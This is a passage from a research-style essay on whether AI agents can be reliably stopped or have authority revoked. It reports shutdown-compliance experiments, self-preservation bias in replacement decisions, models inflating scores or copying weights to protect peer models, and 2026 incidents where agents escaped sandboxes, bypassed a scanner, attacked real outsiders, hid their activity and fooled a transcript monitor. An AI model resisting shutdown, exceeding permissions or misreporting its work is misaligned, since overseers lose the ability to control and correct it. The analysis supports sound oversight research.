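Part of this dispute is about definitions. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, Gemini had an incentive to avoid shutdown while its answers were unsubmitted, whatever its reasoning was. Ambiguity can explain why the order to stop did not outweigh that incentive, so both explanations can be true. The escape-room reading is a bigger problem for the experiment, because the behavior of a model that suspects a puzzle is weak evidence of how a model would behave if it believed it was at work.

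### Stop orders during ordinary work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues replaced the puzzle with ordinary software work in *ShutdownMod* (October 2026). They cut off recordings of agents at work partway through, inserted an order to stop, and asked a model for the next reply. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs to fix; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of hard command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real sessions with coding agents. Seven models each received six kinds of order at ten points in 50 recordings from each source, for a total of 63,000 tests.

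One of the six orders simply told the agent to stop. The others cited an emergency halt by a human overseer, a production outage, a scheduled shutdown, the cancellation of the task, and a nearly exhausted budget. Every order carried a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model had been told in advance how to recognise the operator's key and could ask for the signature to be checked. It could then stop, defer the order or reject it. It could also stop without checking.

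The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model deferred, rejected the order or tried to carry on working.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
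| **All models** | **0.8** | **3.6** | **1.4** |

These percentages leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the work, many of them presumably empty or malformed. An operator who needs an agent to stop would count those as failures too. By that measure, the models failed to stop in 3.2% of tests on SWE-bench, 9.7% on Terminal-Bench and 3.3% on SWE-chat. Fable 5, for example, never refused on Terminal-Bench but was recorded as stopping in only 93.9% of tests.

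Small rates of noncompliance matter when an operator has many agents to stop. If each of twenty sub-agents independently had a 3.6% chance of not complying, the chance of all twenty complying would be $0.964^{20}$, or about 48%.

The results count against assumption 5. Qwen refused about one in 110 orders on SWE-bench but more than one in nine on Terminal-Bench, so testing it only on SWE-bench would have underestimated how often it refused on Terminal-Bench. The three settings also used different interfaces and scoring rules, so the tasks alone may not explain the gap, but real deployments differ in their interfaces too.

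#### Refusals after a successful check

Some models did not stop even after checking the signature and confirming that the order was genuine, so doubt about who sent it can't explain these refusals. Such cases made up 60.8% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then deferred it because its fix was finished but not yet submitted.

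The SWE-chat figure probably overstates defiance, however. About four in five refusals there after a successful check were deferrals. In 18.5% of all annotated non-compliant SWE-chat replies, the model accepted the order in writing without asking for a delay, then chose "defer". This looks more like a mistake in choosing the option than resistance. Such replies were especially common when the order was a plain request to stop, which Qwen failed to obey in 18.2% of SWE-chat tests.

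The instructions were also somewhat ambiguous. They listed deferring and rejecting among the possible replies, and they did not state that stopping took priority over the task. Adding that statement had removed resistance in the maths test. An agent that verified an order and then deferred it may have interpreted the instructions as allowing it to finish first, even though most of the orders were to terminate immediately.

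Models that checked the signature complied more often. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen refused 1.8% of the time after a successful check and 28.7% of the time otherwise. Checking may not have caused this difference, because Qwen chose when to check and may have skipped the check when it was going to carry on anyway.

#### What the models gave as reasons

Biyani and colleagues used another model to label the reason in each non-compliant reply. On SWE-bench, 52.1% of these replies gave no reason, and the most common stated reason, at 14.4%, was that the work was nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% described the order as suspicious and 22.0% gave priority to the task, as did 25.8% on SWE-chat. A few replies treated the order as a deadline. For example, Kimi's reply to a budget warning was that it needed to apply its fix quickly.

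Such statements are weak evidence about causes. A model may give a plausible reason that played no part in its choice, and the labels record only what it wrote. On Terminal-Bench, for example, most of the suspicion came from Qwen, and few of the suspicious replies came after the model had run the check that would have shown whether the order was genuine. An agent that honestly doubts an order and can verify it in one step should do so. Qwen may have learned to dismiss unexpected text as an attack, or it may have used doubt as a convenient reason to continue, and the label is the same in both cases.

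The reason given for the order also made a difference. Non-compliance was lowest in all three settings when the task was cancelled, between 0.3% and 1.1%. The incentive explanation predicts this, because the agent gains nothing by finishing work that nobody will use. But the ambiguity explanation predicts it too, because a cancelled task no longer conflicts with the order to stop. The six orders also differed in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of cancelling the task.

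#### Early and late orders

An agent with a single task has more to gain from carrying on near the end, when a few more steps would complete it. Consistent with this, DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6% in the first tenth of the SWE-bench recordings to 6.1% in the last, and from 1.0% to 8.7% on Terminal-Bench. Across all models, SWE-bench replies also described the work as nearly finished more often towards the end.

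On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called fewer late orders suspicious. On SWE-chat, the rate for all models together stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%. The effect of timing is therefore not consistent, and one explanation probably doesn't cover every model. An order's position is also only a rough measure of the work remaining, since it is based on the number of messages rather than completed work.

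### Obeying the operator and obeying anyone

Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues tested the same orders as plain text. They also planted one of the orders, the emergency halt by a human overseer, in files and query results that the agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. Stopping counted as a failure in this case, because an agent should ignore an order it finds in its data, where anyone with write access could have put it.

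The published non-compliance rates are slightly misleading for comparing the runs without signatures to the main runs, because only the runs without signatures counted every reply that didn't stop as non-compliant. The table instead gives the share of Terminal-Bench replies that did not register a stop, which means the same thing in both sets of runs.

| Model | Did not stop, signed orders | Did not stop, unsigned orders | Stopped by a planted order |
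|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped more often when they could verify the order. The seventh, DeepSeek, stopped much less often. The published rates, 8.5% with signatures and 6.7% without, show little of this drop. Most of DeepSeek's extra failures were replies that neither stopped nor continued the work, so it may have had trouble with the more complicated procedure.

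When orders were unsigned, the models that obeyed genuine orders most were often the easiest to stop with planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 96% of genuine orders and 26 of the 32 planted ones. Qwen ignored every planted order, but also nearly half of the genuine ones. At the air base, the officer could easily stop an agent like Gemini, but so could an intruder able to write to a log file that the agent reads. An agent like Qwen would ignore the intruder, but it would often ignore the officer too.

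The trade-off isn't strict, though. DeepSeek obeyed most genuine orders and only 5 planted ones. The planted orders used the wording of the overseer's emergency halt, and the trade-off is weaker still when only genuine orders with that wording are compared. Five of the seven models, including Kimi, obeyed every such genuine order on Terminal-Bench, yet Kimi stopped for only 5 of the 32 planted ones. Some models can evidently use context to tell genuine orders from planted ones at least part of the time.

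Signatures should help with both problems, but these experiments show only that they help most models obey the operator. The experiments do not show how well signatures protect a model from an impostor, because the planted orders appeared only in the runs without signatures, and in the main tests on the two benchmarks, every accepted request for a check confirmed the order.

The wording also mattered more without signatures. On SWE-bench, Gemini obeyed every plain request to stop but carried on after 38% of budget warnings, so a developer who tested only plain requests would have found nothing wrong.

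### Shortcuts when something is about to end the work

In *Instrumental Choices*, published in May 2026, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues put the pressure to stop in the agent's surroundings instead of the conversation. They built seven small simulated workplaces with policies, logs, records and tools. In three of them, something was about to interrupt the work: maintenance would pause a software rollout, a cost control would end a training run, or the virtual machine that held an unfinished analysis would go out of service. In the other four, the agent ran short of budget or computing time, had to pass an audit, or had notes to leave for its next shift.

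Each workplace had an official way to do the job and a shortcut, such as overriding the maintenance pause. Every task had eight versions. Apart from the baseline, these varied whether anyone was watching, how clear the rules were, how high the stakes were, whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether the shortcut was useful, and whether the official way was open. Ten models attempted each version of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Programs checked the system's state to determine whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had taken the shortcut, so the scores did not depend on the agent's account of its work.

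Models took shortcuts in 86 runs, 73 of them in three tasks. Two of these tasks, the rollout and the virtual machine, involved an approaching interruption. The third was the budget task. A later review of the 86 runs found three in which the agent had probably not taken a real shortcut.

Blocking the official route made shortcuts much more common, but most agents still accepted failure. Only 12% of the valid runs with a blocked route ended with the task complete. In the budget task, for example, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 both tried the official steps and were still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped, while GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later.

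An incentive and a trained habit of persistence could each explain the increase in shortcuts. Ambiguity explains it less well, because the rules forbade the shortcut as clearly in the blocked version as in the baseline. In 69 of the 83 cases that survived review, the agent had opened the relevant policy or a document that stated the limit before it acted, although this doesn't prove that it took in the limit.

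In their follow-up with the two Gemini models, the researchers also let the agents end a blocked task by reporting that they were blocked, which counted as completing the job. This reduced shortcuts as much as the policy reminder did, and 14 of the 18 runs ended in a report. If an agent wants to bring its task to an accepted end, the option to report removes much of its incentive to get there by other means. The reminder cut shortcuts from 7 of 9 runs to none with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 6 of 9 to 4 with Gemini 3 Flash.

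Some agents also misdescribed what they had done. One called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't take this as proof of deliberate deception, but an operator who relied on such a report would have no reason to revoke the agent's authority.

### Asking a model about its own replacement

An operator might also ask an agent whether a newer system should replace it. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues tested how far a model's answer depends on the role it plays. They gave each model the test scores of two AI systems, the newer one slightly better on average. The model played the current system, which faced replacement, in one version and the proposed successor in the other, with the same scores in both.

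A model that thinks the improvement too small to justify switching should think so in either role. The "self-preservation rate" is the share of scenarios in which it doesn't:

$$\text{SPR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{keep the old system when playing it, and replace it when playing the new one}\}.$$

Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of 23 models had a rate above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 had the highest, 77.7%. When models played the old system, they often cited the cost or risk of switching, but dismissed those costs when they played the successor.

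Either role could have caused the inconsistency, so the researchers also asked each model to judge as an outsider. The outsider often kept the old system when the gap was small and chose the new one when it was larger. The successor's choices mostly agreed with the outsider's, but in the most biased models the old system's choices did not, which suggests that reluctance to be replaced caused most of the inconsistency.

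This result is harder to explain by an incentive from an assigned task. If the aim is good performance, a better successor serves it, so the task gives the old system no reason to protect its position. The remaining explanation is a learned tendency, and role-play is a likely candidate. A model that plays the incumbent may argue for the incumbent because the role calls for it. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that they measured choices, not motives.

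They also told one model, Qwen3-30B, to accept replacement. This lowered its rate from 76.6% to 32.1%, and the rate of a version trained to reason at length from 33.2% to 3.2%. They interpret the remaining 32.1% as evidence of a robust objective that competes with instructions. That seems too strong, because the effect nearly vanished in the version trained to reason. A model that follows instructions unreliably would produce the same result.

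The bias persisted when the old system was a known security risk. Across the six models tested this way, the rate ranged from 30.8% to 78.4%, higher than before for three and lower for three. A low rate can also be a problem. With real products and published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by systems with worse scores. Such an agent would give up its authority easily, but its advice about whether to do so would be of little use.

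### Protecting other models and ending rivals

If models resist shutdown only to finish their own tasks, they should have no reason to prevent the shutdown of another model. Dawn Song's team at Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested this with seven models at a fictional company. According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn 2026), one model had to evaluate another or manage its files, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The researchers did not instruct the model to prevent that.

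All seven models protected the other model at least some of the time. Some inflated its scores, and some copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused the task and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

The assigned task gave these models no incentive to protect the other model, and doing so often meant doing the task badly. Ambiguous instructions seem an unlikely cause for the same reason. The remaining explanations are those the team lists, which include role-play, imitation of training data, a notion of harm that training has extended to AI systems, and a real motive to preserve models. The first three are learned tendencies. The last might be a goal that training produced, which would create its own incentives.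 Song told Kahn that the team does not know which explanation is right.

Models also treated their own shutdown differently when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when it knew of another model, and in 1% when it didn't. An operator who tested it alone would have missed nearly all of this behavior, so assumption 5 fails here too.

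Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 includes an episode in which agents ended the processes of rival agents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the same report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Ending a rival's process is not resistance to an operator. Agents might do it because the rival is using something they need, or from a habit of clearing obstacles. Telling which would require testing whether they still do it when they gain nothing from it. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic expects dealings between agents to become very common, so the question will matter more.

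### What the experiments leave out

Assumption 1 is about a stop that is still to come, but most of the tests begin when the order arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown would count as fully compliant in their tests. This gap seems serious given the earlier argument about goals, because even an agent that never disobeys an order may have a reason to prevent one. The replacement study comes closest to testing this, since advice can influence a decision to revoke, but its models only answered a question and had no chance to shape what the operator knew beforehand.

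The tests also provide little evidence about revoking only part of an agent's authority. Nobody told an agent to give up one permission, let it keep working with the rest, and checked whether it reached the blocked result another way.

The goals in the stop tests came from the instructions. A statement that stopping takes priority might have less effect on an agent that acquired its goal in training, like the model that Anthropic trained on faulty tasks. One reader of the maths study proposed replacing the maths task with a goal that developers had trained into the model, and a researcher on the team expected such a model to resist more strongly.

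Finally, these tests measure whether a model agrees to stop, not whether all its activity then ends. In ShutdownMod, the models' commands never ran, and the recorded agents had no live sub-agents or queued work that could have continued after a model replied "stop".

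## Agents that exceeded or worked around their permissions in 2026

In 2026 several AI agents extended their own reach to systems that nobody had meant them to touch, whereas at Knight Capital staff had extended the router's reach by accident. In both cases the reach changed after installation, which people who rely on an off switch usually assume won't happen (assumption 3). Two developers and a government institute published detailed accounts of the 2026 incidents, and sometimes replayed the events with changes to see what would have stopped the agent.

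### Widening, routing around and misreading

An agent widens its authority when it gains authority that its operator did not grant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 did this during a security exercise against a fictional company. The model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials that one of those systems leaked to enter a real security vendor's live database.

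OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, while working on a problem, noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions. The solutions were private, but the model tried to retrieve them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model got past the scanner and stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so.

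An agent misreads its permissions when it wrongly believes an action is allowed. In another of Anthropic's exercises, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

An operator would have to revoke authority differently in each case. Opus 4.7 might have stopped if told that it lacked permission. The OpenAI model had already identified the scanner as a safeguard against what it was doing, so withdrawing another permission might only have added another obstacle for it to get past. If Mythos 5's operator had revoked everything it had granted, the vendor's credentials would still have worked, because the operator had not issued them.

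### A model that kept trying

OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a limit in their sandbox, but the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

In one internal test, an OpenAI model entered the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then submitted the result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. The model partly misread its conflicting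 instructions, but the sandbox was there to block outside access, and nothing in the contest rules permitted the model to leave it.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and six later record-setting entries cite it, so revoking the model's access could not have undone its influence.

Many controls on AI assistants check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and requiring the user's approval for sensitive ones. OpenAI found that every step of a long run can look acceptable even when the steps together produce a result nobody would have approved. MCAS had a similar flaw because it limited each movement of the stabilizer but not the total.

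A long run also gives the agent more attempts at getting past a control. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, an agent that makes 500 attempts has a chance of $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%, of getting through at least once. The chance is probably higher in practice, because the agent can learn from its failures what the control doesn't block.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which its models had been bad at. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run rather than single actions. If the model seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done in a long session.

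OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating seems too lenient in at least one case, in which the model issued a command that would have ended every process it was able to end on its machine. The command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

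### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents. After discovering a fourth that this search had missed, it searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them. A Claude model then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This suggests that such incidents had been rare at Anthropic, but it doesn't give a rate of misbehaviour, since most of the transcripts presumably offered no chance to reach an outside system.

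All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of data by breaking into a practice system. The instructions didn't state which systems the model was allowed to attack. They stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

| Model | What it did | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and entered a security vendor's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing more |
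| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its own target shut down on schedule | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its target | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read someone's personal information | The session ran out of its token budget |

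None of the attacks in the table ended on an operator's order. Two ended because a session ran out of time or budget, much as a lease expires, without anybody having to notice the problem.

An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up its task, which is surprising if agents are expected to hold on to their authority. It had accidentally made its target unreachable and recognised that the exercise was now impossible, but another configuration mistake prevented it from ending the task. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it looked for the target elsewhere.

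#### What would have stopped them

To find out what caused the first three incidents, Anthropic changed the evidence the models saw and reran them from chosen points in the transcripts.

| What Opus 4.7 saw | Reruns in which it acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| The original transcript | 69% |
| Added evidence that the company was a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
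| A message in the user's turn that access was prohibited | 0% |

After the notice, nearly all remaining actions only read pages or data. Evidence that the company was real made no difference because Opus 4.7 already accepted that. When Anthropic asked, it identified the company as real 89% of the time, but it also described its access as authorised 75% of the time. It raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

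Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When it had stronger evidence of a real target around the time it committed to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, the same as without the stronger evidence. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet made it abandon the original attack every time, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

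Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time, classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified them as real about 1% of the time. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

Mythos 5 is probably less controllable than Opus 4.7, but the contrast between their results may exaggerate the difference because the two tests weren't the same. Opus 4.7 received statements about permission, while Mythos 5 received clues about whether its target was real. When Anthropic instead reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns.

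The effect of that reminder faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 55% of reruns when one turn of its own activity came between the reminder and the decision, and in 40% when there were three. Those turns seem to have come from the original transcript, so the model was reading a history in which it had already ignored the reminder. An agent that obeys an order to stop takes no further turns, so the result is more worrying for partial revocation, where an order withdrawing one permission has to keep its effect while the agent goes on working.

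### The UK AI Security Institute's case

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its security exercises had acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models, and this happened in 10 of them. Mythos 5 did it in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one of its 35.

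In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainer, who rejected it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. The agents therefore broke no explicit rule, though few people would think that a security test includes deceiving strangers. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution. But agents targeted outsiders even in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve it as intended.

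Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the case for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They reran Mythos 5 in simulation from just before it submitted the malicious code. Long-running agents periodically replace their full record with a summary, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of them, Mythos 5 mostly answered direct questions correctly, saying that an attack was out of scope and would harm someone. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 reruns.

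The researchers then added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, but it continued to attack in 3 of 25 reruns (12%). That rate is similar to the 10% that Anthropic found immediately after its reminder. This test is about as close as any of these studies comes to withdrawing a permission. Operators would normally put such an order in a message, which might work better than a summary.

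### Does it happen again, and with other models?

Anthropic and AISI both built simulated exercises to measure how often models repeat this behaviour. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. AISI counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
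|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% |

Anthropic's rates are probably higher than an ordinary exercise would produce, because the model that ran its simulations actively tried to bring out misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the tested model also said, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. In the exercise run by Järviniemi and colleagues, the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, so their low rates may partly reflect good behaviour under observation.

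AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Its behavior is even harder to judge because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its actions were still outside its assigned task.

Anthropic thought that behaviour as severe as that in its four incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything, but milder versions do occur. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government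 agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and found minimal impact. According to a summary on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, the cases arose in tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, and in most cases Claude got around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish the task as given.

### Incentives or habits?

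Anthropic found no sign that the agents in its four incidents had any goal beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. AISI also concluded that its agents were trying to solve the exercise, even when they used deception. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that agents want power or survival for their own sake. The agents' behavior could still result from incentives the task created or from a habit of persistence.

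The agents mostly went outside their permissions after the permitted route had failed, which supports the explanation based on incentives. One target had shut down, another had become unreachable, and Opus 4.7 attacked the real company only after about 1,800 actions against the intended target. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back from an attack in AISI's simulations, they mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the attack being out of scope. This also supports the explanation, because a planner that aimed only to complete the task would hold back for the same reasons.

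The models behaved differently when they could end a task or report that it was blocked, which also supports this reading. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task within four turns of finding its target gone in every rerun. At a later point, after it had begun producing text about whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in 40% of reruns. The option to report a blocked task had a similar effect on the two Gemini models.

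The first evidence for habit is that Mythos 5 did severe harm more than twice as often as its successors in the same exercise, with the same task and opportunities. Anthropic can point to a likely cause in training. It had built some impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, but it left them out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy and partly because staff found the version trained without them more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. A version trained on more of these tasks had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4 for the released model.

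In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the OpenAI case similarly. In his view, OpenAI trained a model not to give up, and the model also kept trying when it met the limits of its sandbox.

Two of the findings about Mythos 5 are also hard to explain by incentives alone. First, a reminder of the rules doesn't change what the agent stands to gain, whether it came one turn ago or three, but its effect fell by more than half as the model's own activity accumulated after it. Second, attacking a maintainer with no connection to the exercise has little chance of producing the flag, so information that the maintainer was unconnected should have removed most of the reason to attack, but Mythos 5 attacked anyway. Incentives could still explain the attack if the model never accepted that information, which is plausible given its habit of explaining such evidence away, but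 the habit would then need an explanation.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Anthropic's records only weakly support this. Its classifiers flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of training episodes, and the rate did not rise during training.

The most plausible explanation combines the two. A blocked task gave each agent a reason to look for another way to finish it, and training largely determined whether the agent did so, as the earlier experiment with 80 exploitable environments also suggests.

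### What this means for revoking authority

None of these incidents tested how an agent responds when someone withdraws a permission in the middle of its work. In the tests where agents were told to stop, they mostly obeyed, and nothing in these incidents contradicts that.

The incidents show that an agent can have access that is missing from its operator's list of what it has granted. By the end of its run, Mythos 5 had an account on a public software repository and another company's credentials, neither of which was on any list of its permissions. Other agents can also inherit such access. In AISI's exercise, one agent posted public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

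If an operator withdraws a permission only by making commands fail, the agent may treat the failure as another obstacle to work around. Anthropic tried a small version of this by replaying the incidents with a filter that checks each action before it runs. Opus 4.7 generally stopped its attack after the filter refused an action. Mythos 5 often tried something similar, and the filter blocked it again. A clear statement that permission has ended should work better than an unexplained error, judging by how Opus 4.7 responded to the message that access was prohibited.

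People can revoke an agent's authority only after they notice a reason to do so. AISI's security team detected the activity in its exercise on 28 July, three days after it began. Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident seven months after it happened. An Anthropic monitor that reads transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor also treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true. With the model's reasoning removed from the transcripts, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

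Once AISI noticed, it ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. OpenAI's pause seems to have gone as smoothly. Both organizations acted on the systems around the agent, so they did not depend on its cooperation. Neither reported any resistance, though the agents may have had no warning. Most of the later repairs also act on the surrounding systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run, and Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could check its safeguards.

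Stopping an agent this way does not undo its earlier actions, and an agent that stops by itself may not undo them either. When the models in AISI's reruns gave up the attack on the maintainer, they typically did not reverse what they had already done.

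## Why authority can outlive the agent that held it

An agent can stop as soon as its operator asks and still cause something to happen days later. Suppose an agent schedules a payment for Friday and its operator stops the agent on Wednesday. The bank still pays on Friday unless someone cancels the payment, even though the agent hasn't resisted being stopped. In this case, two assumptions that people usually make when they rely on an off switch are false: that the switch controls all of a system's authority (assumption 2) and that nothing the system started continues after it stops (assumption 4).

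### What can carry authority

Zhu and Wang use the word "carrier" for anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise authority. An agent that has worked for a few hours may have created several kinds of carrier.

| Carrier | Example | Why it outlasts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Derived credential | The agent uses its token to obtain a key to a database | The database checks the key and may never look at the token again |
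| Sub-agent | A helper that searches logs on another machine | It has its own process and often its own credential |
| Queued job | An order waiting for another program to carry it out | The other program is still running |
| Timer | A script set to run at midnight | The clock starts it |
| Reservation | A hold on stock or on a hotel room | Another program can turn the hold into a purchase |
| Accepted operation | A bank transfer in processing | The bank has already checked permission |

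Accepted operations are the hardest to revoke. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the term "effect frontier" for the last moment at which someone can still prevent an action's effect. Revocation has to be in force before that moment. A later refund or repair may make up for the effect but doesn't prevent it.

### What the common measures prove

Operators have four common ways to take authority back, and each gives good evidence about one carrier and little about the rest.

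Cancelling a task may not stop the work. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server can acknowledge a cancellation without committing to stop. The program that sent the cancellation may delete its records of the task at once and doesn't have to check again. This saves effort, but the operator may lose the easiest way to find out what happened to a slow job. The Agentic AI Foundation gives video conversion and database migration as examples of the jobs these tasks are for. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page on cancelling tasks that one agent has given another, says only that the caller should expect no more updates if the agent supports cancellation, so a lack of updates isn't evidence that the work has stopped.

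The second measure is to end the agent's process. This is worth doing early because a stopped program can't create more carriers, but stopping it doesn't affect the existing ones.

An operator can also revoke a token. In the OAuth standard, a program uses refresh tokens to get new access tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues require servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens. Revoking only the refresh token may therefore leave an access token working until it expires, and revoking only the access token may leave the agent able to get another.

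Under the standard, a server also reports success when the token in the request was never valid, because an invalid token needs no revoking. This can mislead an operator, since a mistyped token produces the same reply as a real revocation. The server also refuses revocation requests from any program other than the one it issued the token to. To revoke a token that the agent obtained from another company, the operator therefore needs the agent's own login details for that company's server, or the company's help.

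The fourth measure is to remove one link in a chain of delegation, which is harder to get right than it sounds.

### Removing one link in a chain

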